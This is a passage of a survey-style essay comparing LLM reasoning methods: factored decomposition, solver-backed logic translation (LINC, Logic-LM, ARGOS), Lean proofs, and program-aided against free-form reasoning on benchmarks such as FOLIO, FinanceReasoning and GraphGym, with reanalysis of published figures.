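Factored decomposition changes both the number of calls and the information each call receives, so either could cause a loss of accuracy. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by comparing two versions of a method that split problems into a fixed series of calls. Each call after the first received only the previous call's output in one version, and that output plus the original problem in the other. The calls, instructions and length limits were otherwise identical.

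They tested 21 open models on 200 problems each from GSM-Hard and MATH-500, a subset of the MATH competition problems. Four of the models did as follows on MATH-500 with a series of four calls:

| Model | One call | Four calls, problem visible | Four calls, problem hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 79.5% | 55.5% | 15.0% |
| gemma-4-12B | 86.5% | 82.0% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% |
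| Granite-4.1-8B | 71.0% | 65.5% | 55.5% |

Hiding the problem lowered accuracy by between 10 and 40.5 points. Extra length doesn't explain why accuracy recovered when the problem was visible. When Bu and colleagues replaced almost all the problem's words with blanks on GSM-Hard, accuracy did not recover at all.

The loss depends heavily on what one call passes to the next. The first call in this series had to list the quantities and the question. For the bagel problem, the list might read "$23, five bagels, $3, how much is left?", which doesn't show whether $3 is the price of one bagel or of all five. In a three-call series, telling gemma-3-12B to also keep the relationships between the quantities reduced the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The same instruction reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500.

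These fixed pipelines withhold more context than factored decomposition, which includes the original question in the calls that write the sub-questions and the final answer. This may be why Radhakrishnan and colleagues lost only about 4 points of accuracy. But the two results suggest that accuracy and faithfulness conflict, because including the original question in every call restores needed information along with any misleading suggestion in the question.

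Even correct sub-questions can lower accuracy. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a case in which a model answered a question correctly when asked directly but failed when it had to follow a correct decomposition, because it didn't know the intermediate facts. Its direct answer probably came from a shortcut. In another case, the model knew the facts but needed the sub-questions to combine them.

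Splitting a task into separate calls can also help. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess* (2025), models had to decide whether a question was worth answering, given the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. A chain of separate prompts improved results consistently, but listing the steps in one prompt did not. When the penalty was small, though, both methods did worse on average than prompts that left out the reward and penalty.

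### Step instructions for reasoning models

Few experiments compare a reasoning model's results on imposed sub-questions with its results when it reasons on its own. One of the best available comparisons is in the table above, in the row for gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model. Splitting its work into four calls lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points when every call included the problem and by 26 points when the problem was hidden. The real losses may be larger, because 16 of its 200 single-call answers hit the length limit. Including the problem in every call increased the models' input by a median of 17% across the study.

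Researchers have tested simpler instructions more directly. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, gave small reasoning models either the sentence "Let's think step by step" or five worked examples. Most of these were distilled models, which learned to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1. Two of them scored as follows, with AIME 2024 being a set of 30 hard competition problems:

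| Model and benchmark | No instruction | "Step by step" | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| R1-8B, MATH | 64.3% | 68.4% | 66.7% |
| R1-8B, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| R1-32B, GSM8K | 82.7% | 92.0% | 83.2% |
| R1-32B, MATH | 42.3% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| R1-32B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% |

Ge and colleagues conclude that such prompts still help reasoning models in most cases, but the large gains are doubtful because the scores without instructions look wrong. Without instructions, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 3 AIME problems and the 8-billion one solved 11, though the larger model would be expected to do better. Many of these responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking, so the prompts may have helped mainly by getting the models to reason at all. The 8-billion model, which did best on AIME without instructions, solved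 only 1 problem with the "step by step" prompt and 7 with worked examples.

The worked examples often made the reasoning shorter. On MATH, many of the correct solutions prompted with worked examples had only about 100 tokens of thinking, apparently because the models copied the length of the examples. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model's average number of reflections, such as "Wait, let me check", fell from 414 per problem to fewer than 3. With hundreds of reflections per problem, the model seems to have been stuck repeating itself rather than checking its work, so the drop is weak evidence of how structure affects a reasoning model that is running normally.

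### Learning to plan and learning to execute

Models seem to have absorbed much of the benefit of imposed structure. A list of sub-questions is only text, so a model that can write one when prompted can learn to write one unprompted if training rewards correct answers. The small gain from least-to-most prompting on GSM8K suggests that this had begun with Codex, and gpt-oss-20B did better with one call than with four. These results are only indirect evidence, because they show that imposed steps helped little or not at all, without showing that the model produced equivalent steps itself. Some researchers now use decomposition in training. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to split problems into sub-questions, which then guide a second model.

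Training cannot replace separate contexts in the same way. A model that lists its own sub-questions in one response can still see the whole original question, including a user's wrong suggestion. It could learn to ignore the suggestion, but separate calls can leave the suggestion out.

An interpreter is also harder for a model to internalize than a plan. A model can learn to imitate an interpreter, but it is still more likely to make a mistake as the number of steps grows. Decomposition makes the steps smaller but doesn't guarantee that the model will carry them out correctly. In one of its 13 failures on SCAN's long commands, Codex split the command correctly and worked out that "run around right" meant four repetitions, but then tripled four and got nine instead of 12.

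## Translation errors in formal logic and machine-checked proof

A Python program for a word problem needs only the quantities that lead to the answer. A translation into formal logic must include even the obvious facts that people leave unstated, because a solver can use only what the formulas state. First-order logic, the most common target language, describes things by their properties and relations. It can state that a rule holds for everything (written ∀) or for at least one thing (∃).

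### Wrong formulas that run

*LINC* (2023) describes a system in which a language model translates a problem into first-order logic and a theorem prover, Prover9, decides whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. One example has two premises: when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge, and Harry read the book *Walden*. The question is whether Harry gains knowledge. The model wrote:

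```
∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y) → Gains(x, Knowledge))
Reads(Harry, Walden)
```

The first line means that for any x and y, if x is a person, x reads y and y is a book, then x gains knowledge. Prover9 returned "uncertain", which is correct for these formulas but the wrong answer to the puzzle, because the formulas don't state that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. Adding `Person(Harry)` and `Book(Walden)` makes the conclusion follow.

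Omitting something from the translation usually leaves the prover unable to reach a conclusion, while reversing a relation can lead it to a false one. In a puzzle from *Logic-LM*, Dan finished second in a golf tournament and above Eve, Amy finished below Eve and above Eli, and Rob also played. The only possible order is Rob, Dan, Eve, Amy, Eli, so Eve came third. GPT-4 numbered the places from 1 to 5 and wrote "Dan finished above Eve" as `Dan > Eve`, which puts him behind her. Because Dan was second, this put Eve first. The solver correctly found the orders that fit these constraints, and the system answered that Rob came third.

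Some wrong translations don't change the answer. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of detecting them on 950 translations that language models had written for the solver Z3, all of which ran. In 260, the solver's verdict matched that of a reference translation, so an accuracy score counts them as successes, but the formulas were not logically equivalent to the reference.

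Comparing verdicts can't separate these translations from good ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a vote among five translations scored 0.863. A 27-billion-parameter language model that Singh and colleagues trained for the purpose scored 0.961. The best available check on the translation was therefore another language model, which can also be wrong.

### What Logic-LM's fallback adds

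Logic-LM translates a problem, runs a solver suited to that kind of problem, and turns the result back into an answer in words. For example, it uses Prover9 for first-order logic and Z3 for the scheduling and assignment puzzles of the American law school admission test.

These are the results for GPT-4. The last two columns show how many of its translations ran and how often those gave the correct answer:

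| Dataset | Free-form | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Correct when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (chains of rules about invented creatures) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter (computer-generated facts and rules) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO (problems written by experts in natural wording) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.2% | 87.6% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
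| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

*Logic-LM* reports an average improvement over chain-of-thought of 18.4% with GPT-3.5 (`text-davinci-003`) and 10.44% with GPT-4. Both figures are relative. Averaging the relative gains on the five datasets gives exactly 10.44% for GPT-4, but 19.6% for GPT-3.5. In percentage points, the average gains are 9.1 with GPT-3.5 and 4.9 with GPT-4.

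Even these smaller figures don't measure the program advantage, because Logic-LM uses chain-of-thought whenever a translation doesn't run. On the law school puzzles, GPT-4's free-form reasoning supplied about two-thirds of the answers listed under Logic-LM in the table. Those answers aren't guaranteed to follow from the stated steps.

Multiplying the last two columns gives the accuracy of the solver without this fallback. For GPT-4, it is 64% on FOLIO and 20% on AR-LSAT, both below free-form reasoning. The average advantage over all five datasets depends on what happens to the translations that fail:

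| When a translation does not run | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses the free-form answer | +9.1 | +4.9 |
| The system guesses at random | +6.3 | +1.2 |
| The problem counts as wrong | −0.3 | −2.9 |

The last row is the strict comparison, though it is harsh for multiple-choice tests, where a guess is sometimes right. Still, the fallback accounts for a large part of the reported gain, and for most of it with GPT-4.

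The other kind of failure occurred on PrOntoQA, where all of GPT-4's translations ran, so the fallback was never used, but about one in six gave the wrong answer. When it reasoned in prose, GPT-4 got almost every problem right. These problems are chains of short deductions that a strong model can follow in text, so the solver has few mistakes to prevent.

Logic-LM can also send the solver's error message back to the model and ask for a corrected translation. On FOLIO, this raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message helps a model fix a missing bracket, but the golf puzzle produces no error message because `Dan > Eve` is a valid constraint.

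### Solver methods and better models on FOLIO

*LINC* compares its system on FOLIO with the best method that doesn't use a solver. It takes a majority vote over ten attempts for each method:

| Model | Best method without a solver | LINC | Difference | LINC translations with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 41.8% | 56.0% | +14.2 | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 62.6% | +7.7 | 24% |
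| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 72.5% | −2.8 | 13% |

Better models made fewer syntax errors in their formulas, but their accuracy improved about twice as much without a solver as with one. For GPT-4, the difference between the two is not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the solver's advantage had disappeared. But it remained on ProofWriter, where GPT-4 scored 98.3% with the solver. GPT-4's free-form reasoning became less accurate there as proofs grew longer, while its accuracy with the solver did not fall.

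The two methods made different mistakes with GPT-4. When LINC answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain-of-thought. But it identified only 60% of the true and false conclusions, compared with 75% for chain-of-thought. This is because a translation that loses information, as in the Harry example, tends to produce "uncertain" and only rarely a wrong "true" or "false". For a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, the solver may be the better choice when the two methods are equally accurate overall.

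Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, found a clearer deficit. They ran LINC and chain-of-thought on five open models, again with ten attempts and a vote. They also tried a version of LINC in which the model explains each sentence before translating it. On the 204 problems of FOLIO's validation set, the results were:

| Model | Free-form | LINC | LINC with explanations |
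|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56.4% | 52.9% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6% | 58.3% | 68.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.5% | 57.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75.5% | 68.1% | 71.1% |

Free-form reasoning was more accurate with every model. On average, it scored 11 points higher than LINC and 5.5 points higher than the version with explanations. Letting the model reason in prose first reduced the deficit, as it did with GPT-4o's programs.

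Bansal and colleagues had expected the solver to help when familiar associations mislead a model. They tested this on 81 FOLIO problems in which earlier researchers had swapped the nouns for implausible ones without changing the logic. LINC's accuracy changed by less than 5 points with every model. Free-form accuracy fell by 26 points with Mistral and 20 with Llama, and barely changed with the other three. LINC was more stable, but free-form reasoning still scored higher on the altered problems with all five models.

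The researchers also sorted the translations that Prover9 rejected, 341 out of 2,040 for plain LINC, by type of error. The two most common errors were unexpected symbols, such as a missing bracket, and predicates with an inconsistent number of arguments, such as `Likes(x, y)` in one line and `Likes(x)` in another. The vote excludes rejected translations, so syntax errors leave a problem unanswered only if all ten attempts fail.

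Errors are harder to catch when a translation runs but its predicates are inconsistent. If a model writes `CuteDog` in one formula and `Dog` in another, Prover9 treats them as unrelated and can't conclude that a cute dog is a dog. Bansal and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to inconsistent translation. When they sent error messages back to the model, more translations ran, but accuracy fell because more translations misstated the problem.

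They also doubt that the answers from chain-of-thought, the more accurate method, depend on its written reasoning. Chain-of-thought answered "uncertain" too rarely, which they take as a sign that models may reproduce the labels most common in training. They also cite earlier experiments in which models kept their answers after researchers had damaged the written reasoning. Neither point is strong evidence about their own results. A bias toward definite answers makes a method less accurate, but it can occur whether or not the answers depend on the written reasoning. They left the test of damaging the reasoning in their own experiments to future work.

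All five models are small by current standards. Syntax errors, at least, have become rare in some newer models. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports only three errors of any kind for `gpt-oss-120b` on the logic benchmark SATBench, but 1,257 execution errors for the coding model `qwen3-coder-next`. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) attributes small models' invalid formulas to unfamiliarity with the solvers' languages and finds that fine-tuning helps a great deal.

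Results from more recent models are mixed. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) compared chain-of-thought with translation of the whole problem for the solver Prover9 on five models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. On FOLIO, free-form reasoning averaged 80.9% and the solver 77.5%, a gap of about six problems out of 182. The solver did better on the hard part of ProverQA, whose problems take six to nine steps (71.5% to 65.0%), and on ProofWriter (97.2% to 87.0%). The chain-of-thought prompt asked for short reasoning, so the free-form scores may understate what the models can do in prose.

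The mixed result fits the identity that splits the gain from execution into slips and rescues. FOLIO's wording causes more translation errors, but free-form reasoning still solves many of the mistranslated problems (rescues). Long chains of simply worded rules cause more errors in free-form reasoning (slips).

### Supplying the missing facts

A model that knows Harry is a person could add that fact when the solver gets stuck. Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, built a system called ARGOS that does this in a loop:

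1. A solver tries to prove or disprove the conclusion. If it can't, it returns all the simple facts that follow from the premises.
2. The model answers the question five times in prose. If the answers agree strongly enough, the system accepts the majority answer.
3. Otherwise, the model proposes a new rule based on one or two of the solver's facts and rates whether the rule is plausible and relevant. A rule that passes joins the premises, and the loop starts again with a lower threshold for agreement.

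In the paper's example, a passage describes an arctic fox turning white in winter, and the question is whether it turns white because white absorbs sunlight. The solver cannot answer until the model adds that white things reflect sunlight.

On a true-or-false version of FOLIO with some background facts removed, ARGOS scored 81% with Llama 3 8B. A vote over 20 free-form solutions, which takes about as much computation, scored 71%. When only the solver could supply answers, ARGOS scored 59%. On CLUTRR, a set of family-relationship puzzles with a much more regular structure, the solver alone scored 72%, the vote 69% and the full system 76%. On FOLIO, the full system's lead over voting fell from 10 points with the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 3 points with the 70-billion version, but on CLUTRR it grew slightly.

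The ARGOS experiments started from translations that had passed a filter, so they mostly exclude the errors that hurt LINC's performance. When Cotnareanu and colleagues included the failed translations, accuracy fell by 2 points on FOLIO and by 9 on QUAIL, a reading comprehension test.

ARGOS does not guarantee faithful reasoning, since many of its answers come from the vote. Even when the solver settles a question, the proof may rest on rules that the model supplied. In a manual check of 50 proposed rules, the model's plausibility judgments were correct 76% of the time. Among correct answers, reviewers still found faithful reasoning in 85% of ARGOS's cases, compared with 72% for ordinary chain-of-thought. They found no faults in the cases that the solver had settled.

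### Proofs in Lean and proofs in prose

Models have to do more in mathematical proof than in logic puzzles. Prover9 finds the deduction by itself once it has the formulas. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the model usually has to write the proof too, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects any mistake in the proof, but it can't check whether the theorem was translated correctly, so Lean will accept a correct proof of a mistranslated theorem.

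Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reasoned directly in Lean. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students, people first translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof found formal proofs for three of them, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

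At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both received the problems in ordinary language and produced proofs in prose within the contest's time limits. People had to check these proofs, with the official coordinators grading Google's and former medalists grading OpenAI's.

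The seven-point improvement can't be credited to prose alone, because the problems, the models and the amount of computation also changed between the two years. Harmonic's Aristotle system reached the same score in 2025 with Lean proofs for five of that year's problems, though it also worked out lemmas in ordinary language before formalizing them. The clearest change is that a system no longer needed a formal language, or people to translate the problems into one, to do well at the olympiad.

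By October 2026, the two approaches had partly merged. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. It warned that the results without a formalization could contain errors. Lean can therefore be used to separate the results a machine has checked from those a mathematician still needs to check.

### Checking after the fact

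Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of how it was produced. A model can therefore try analogies, follow false leads and reason in any language before writing the result in Lean. If the formalization fails, the mathematician still has an unchecked argument, whereas a system constrained to take its answer from the formal version would have no answer.

A proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem as formally stated, but it doesn't show how the model found the proof. That hardly matters to a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more to someone reading the written steps to learn why a model recommended something, because a model can reach a conclusion for one reason and then give a valid argument based on other reasons.

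Canoğlu and Qara offer one of the few direct comparisons outside mathematics between translating a whole problem and checking reasoning afterward. In their hybrid, the model writes its reasoning as a list of claims, each with the premises or earlier claims that support it, and gives a verdict. Prover9 then checks each step separately. If the model's verdict is "true" or "false", the system keeps it, whatever the checks show. If the verdict is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to settle the question from the premises and the steps that passed.

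The hybrid averaged 88.4% on FOLIO and 78.8% on ProverQA, about 11 and 7 points higher than translating the whole problem. It also beat chain-of-thought on both. The models rarely gave a wrong definite answer. They typically erred by taking several valid steps and then stopping too early, which a prover can repair.

Most of the improvement came from giving Prover9 a second attempt at the question, even without the model's steps. Adding checked steps helped further on FOLIO and ProverQA but not on ProofWriter. Adding unchecked steps lowered average accuracy by more than two points.

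Prover9 changed 378 "uncertain" verdicts, and 326 of the changes were correct. Of the 52 incorrect changes, 41 came from translations that contradicted themselves. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the prover could prove whichever statement it tried first.

The checks also give some indication of how reliable the answers are when the prover did not change them. On FOLIO, the model's original verdict was right 87.4% of the time when every step passed and 78.5% when only some did. This difference can help users decide which answers a person should review, but it is much weaker evidence than a proof. Canoğlu and Qara recommend the hybrid to users who need accuracy, and they recommend whole-problem translation to those who need a certificate.

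## Reasoning models: program against long reasoning in text

Reasoning models do some checking in ordinary text, without a prover. DeepSeek trained R1, for example, from the base version of its V3 model by reinforcement learning on math and coding problems. For math, the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one, not on the individual steps. A solution that prices five $3 bagels at $18 and then adds "wait, five threes are 15" earns the reward, while one that continues with 18 does not. Over many problems, this favored solutions that recheck a sum or abandon a failing approach.

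Such training should remove execution errors that a model can spot on a second look, such as a wrong product or a dropped term. It should help less when a calculation has thousands of steps, because checking the calculation is as long and error-prone as doing it. The training may also improve programs, since a reasoning model can think through the problem in prose before it writes code. The advantage of programs should therefore shrink on short calculations and remain on long ones.

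### Finance questions in text and in code

The most direct test is to score one reasoning model both ways on the same questions. *FinanceReasoning* (2025), a benchmark of numerical problems in finance, has such scores for six reasoning models. It also tested DeepSeek-V3, the instruct model that shares its base with R1. Each cell gives free-form accuracy, then program-aided accuracy, then the program advantage:

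| Model | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) | 66.8 / 75.6 (+8.8) | 85.2 / 87.3 (+2.1) | 87.2 / 86.9 (−0.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2 / 85.3 (+2.1) | 91.1 / 89.8 (−1.3) | 89.8 / 89.2 (−0.6) |
| o1 | 81.1 / 89.1 (+8.0) | 89.7 / no score | 88.0 / no score |
| o3-mini | 77.3 / 84.0 (+6.7) | 87.8 / 88.6 (+0.8) | 88.8 / 88.1 (−0.7) |
| o1-mini | 71.4 / 83.6 (+12.2) | 86.2 / 86.9 (+0.7) | 85.6 / 87.0 (+1.4) |
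| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 70.6 / 81.5 (+10.9) | 85.2 / 87.2 (+2.0) | 88.8 / 86.6 (−2.2) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5 / 61.8 (−1.7) | 81.1 / 72.8 (−8.3) | 83.5 / 74.9 (−8.6) |

Comparing V3 with R1 comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. On the hard questions, R1 was 16.4 points more accurate than V3 when reasoning in text and 9.7 points more accurate with programs, so the advantage of programs fell from 8.8 points to 2.1.

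Programs kept a larger advantage over text for OpenAI's models. Using programs cut o1's errors on the hard questions by 42% and R1's by 12%, although the two models were about equally accurate in text. The highest score on the hard questions was 89.1%, from o1 with programs, and the highest text score was 83.2%, from R1. On the medium and easy questions, the two formats scored within about two points of each other for every model except QwQ-32B-Preview.

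QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, did worse with programs than with reasoning in text on all three sets. It may have been bad at writing code, as `text-davinci-001` was in 2022, since training a model to reason at length does not guarantee that it writes usable code.

### Where the program gets its data

*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that can be much longer. Its benchmark, GraphGym, has 202 tasks on graphs (networks of nodes and connections) with 10 to 10,000 nodes. One task is to find the shortest route between two nodes, and another is to count the separate pieces that remain after certain connections are removed.

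Wang and colleagues tested 15 models with both text and code, and all of them did better with code, by an average of 22.3 points. The advantage was 26.4 points for R1 and 16.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model. R1, the reasoning model, seems to have needed the interpreter more.

The two formats received their data differently, however. In the text condition, the prompt contained the whole graph. The code score averages two conditions, one with the graph in the prompt and one in which the program read it from a file. When the graph was in the prompt, the model had to write a function that solves the task and also reproduce the graph for that function to work on. The headline scores test only the function, on a correct copy of the graph that the evaluation software supplies. Wang and colleagues separately report what happens when the model's own copy has to be right too:

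| How the program gets the graph | Programs | Free-form | Program advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads a file | 63.1% | 28.5% | +34.6 |
| The graph is in the prompt, and the software supplies a correct copy | 39.0% | 28.5% | +10.5 |
| The graph is in the prompt, and the model copies it | 24.5% | 28.5% | −4.0 |

(The free-form figure is the average for the same 15 models.)

The third row shows the strict form of program-aided reasoning on a problem stated in text, where programs were less accurate than free-form reasoning. The models extracted the graph correctly only 54.5% of the time. This is the same kind of translation error as GPT-4 writing "steelmaker" for "steelmake" in the word-sorting test, but with hundreds of connections to copy. A developer can avoid it by keeping the data in files, which many real tasks allow.

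### Fifteen models on small graphs

On ten-node graphs, the prompt is short and the format of the data matters much less. These are the accuracies for graphs of that size, with the programs reading from a file, next to the published advantage across all graph sizes. "Either" marks models that can run with or without long reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran reasoning models in their default configurations.

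| Model | Type | Free-form | Programs | Advantage, 10 nodes | Published advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Either | 84.8% | 85.6% | +0.8 | +7.8 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 83.5% | 85.9% | +2.4 | +16.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Either | 83.0% | 87.3% | +4.3 | +16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 77.6% | 86.9% | +9.3 | +26.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Either | 70.1% | 86.6% | +16.5 | +31.8 |
| R1-Distill-70B | Reasoning | 68.3% | 72.4% | +4.1 | +19.0 |
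| Qwen3-32B | Either | 68.1% | 84.3% | +16.2 | +20.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Instruct | 60.3% | 68.1% | +7.8 | +21.3 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Reasoning | 60.2% | 81.7% | +21.5 | +25.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Instruct | 59.4% | 78.7% | +19.3 | +23.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Instruct | 41.4% | 59.2% | +17.8 | +21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct | 33.9% | 37.4% | +3.5 | +13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Instruct | 31.7% | 71.3% | +39.6 | +37.4 |
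| Llama 3.3 70B | Instruct | 28.2% | 65.7% | +37.5 | +31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 13.0% | 39.8% | +26.8 | +23.2 |

The advantage of programs over reasoning in text at ten nodes averages 22 points for the seven instruct models and 9 for the other eight. It is largest for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which program fairly well but reason badly in text. It is small for Qwen2.5-7B, which does both badly, and for Gemma 4, o4-mini and V3.2, which do both well. The three versions of GPT-3 showed the same pattern on GSM8K.

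Part of the trend is automatic, because a low text score leaves more room for a large advantage. Answer format may also have lowered some text scores, because the grader looked for the answer between special tags. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-72B often scored below the smaller model in its family because it gave long, conversational replies.

On graphs with 100 nodes and an average of 881 connections, programs' advantage returned even for the strongest models. Among cases that produced a valid result, o4-mini was right 61.1% of the time in text and 85.8% with programs that read a file. V3.2 scored 57.3% and 86.2%, and R1 scored 37.7% and 88.2%.

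R1's text score probably understates what it can do. Wang and colleagues normally capped output at 8,192 tokens, but reasoning models can need far more. One that Amonkar and colleagues studied averaged over 26,000. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues with very long inputs, Nemotron 3 Super used up its output limit on reasoning before reaching a final answer. R1 and V3.2 were almost equally accurate with code over the whole benchmark (61.5% and 60.8%), so the difference between their published code advantages comes almost entirely from R1's lower text score.

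Programs that read the graph from a file lost little accuracy on larger graphs. Excluding cases logged as errors, V3.2's programs were right 87.3% of the time at ten nodes and 86.0% at 10,000. The published accuracy falls at 10,000 nodes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to programs that ran too long, but the scoring seems to have counted missing graphs as failures. The benchmark has no graph of that size for 84 of its tasks, and each task comes in two wordings, so 168 cases are missing. This is exactly the number of errors recorded for o4-mini and three other models.

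Making tasks harder had a different effect from making graphs larger. Combining four tasks into one roughly halved the program advantage for Llama 3.3 70B, from 37.9 points on a single task to 17.9, but hardly changed it for R1 and o4-mini. A combined task takes more steps to carry out but is also harder to translate into a correct program.

### Thousands of moves written by hand

A dispute in 2025 concerned the same difference between knowing a procedure and carrying it out at length. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

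Shojaee and colleagues had reasoning models and comparable instruct models solve puzzles by writing out every move. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on how reasoning models reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author. He objected that the largest solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also asked several models to write a program to print the moves for fifteen discs, and reported that they did very well. This was a quick test, and Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

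The point about unsolvable puzzles held up better than the one about output limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran two of the puzzles and found that models easily solved large river crossings once the impossible ones were removed, but still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves. Another reply, *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With these tools, reasoning models outperformed their instruct counterparts at every level of difficulty.

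Both sides could be right about what they measured, because a model can write a correct Hanoi program and still be unable to carry it out step by step in text. A model that averaged one error per 1,000 moves would finish eight discs 77% of the time but fifteen discs practically never. The program is a few lines long whatever the number of discs, so adding discs doesn't give the model more chances to make an error when writing it. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, which makes Hanoi an easy case for code. The replies are therefore weak evidence about puzzles for which a model would have to invent the procedure.

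### The missing programs of Claude Opus 4.6

The comparison of text, simulated code and executed code by Tong and colleagues included a small run with two newer models, on 350 algorithmic problems. As published, executed programs beat free-form reasoning by 54.01% to 42.57% for GPT-5.4 and by 77.54% to 52.73% for Claude Opus 4.6. But these percentages use different denominators:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
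|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers, correct out of scored | 149 of 350 | 174 of 330 |
| Executed programs, correct out of scored | 175 of 324 | 107 of 138 |
| Program advantage as published | +11.4 | +24.8 |
| Program advantage if every missing case is wrong | +7.4 | −19.1 |

Opus shows a large accuracy advantage with programs, but more than 200 of its 350 program results are missing. If all the missing results count as failures, its accuracy is 31% with programs and 50% in text.

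This checks how much the result depends on the scoring, and it does not replace the published figure. Tong and colleagues give no reason for the missing cases. They may be responses that the software could not parse, like those left out of the grok-code-fast-1 result. The experiment required answers in a rigid data format, so Opus may have written good programs that the software could not read. The 138 scored programs may also come from easier problems than the missing cases do.

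Opus's program advantage could be positive or negative, depending on the missing cases. It would be +41 points if all its missing programs were right and all its missing text answers were wrong, and −25 points in the opposite case. For GPT-5.4, the same extremes are about +15 and +7 points, so its advantage on these problems is positive however the missing programs would have scored.

GPT-5.4 also solved 145 of the 350 problems when it simulated its programs in text, compared with at least 175 when Python ran them. So it still made errors simulating its own code, though much less often than the six models in the main experiment, for which execution added 31 points.

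An unreadable program is still a failure for someone using a constrained design, because it gives no answer. The developer can often fix this by asking again or relaxing the format.

### Code in place of reinforcement learning

An interpreter might also be a low-compute substitute for reasoning training. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) paired four instruct models with reasoning models from the same developers and let only the instruct models run code.

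In the CodeAdapt method, code use is optional. The model has at most ten turns, and after each one it receives whatever its code printed. One task is to write a four-sentence paragraph in which each sentence ends with a given word. In the paper's example, the model drafts the paragraph itself, runs code to check the endings, finds a mistake and corrects it.

The method also provides two worked examples, which the model produces itself from five practice problems for each task:

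1. The model attempts each practice problem six times, with a chance to retry.
2. The system takes the best three attempts at each problem and tries each one as the worked example for the other four problems.
3. The two solutions that help most go into the prompt.

The second step filters out lucky answers and tricks that work on only one problem.

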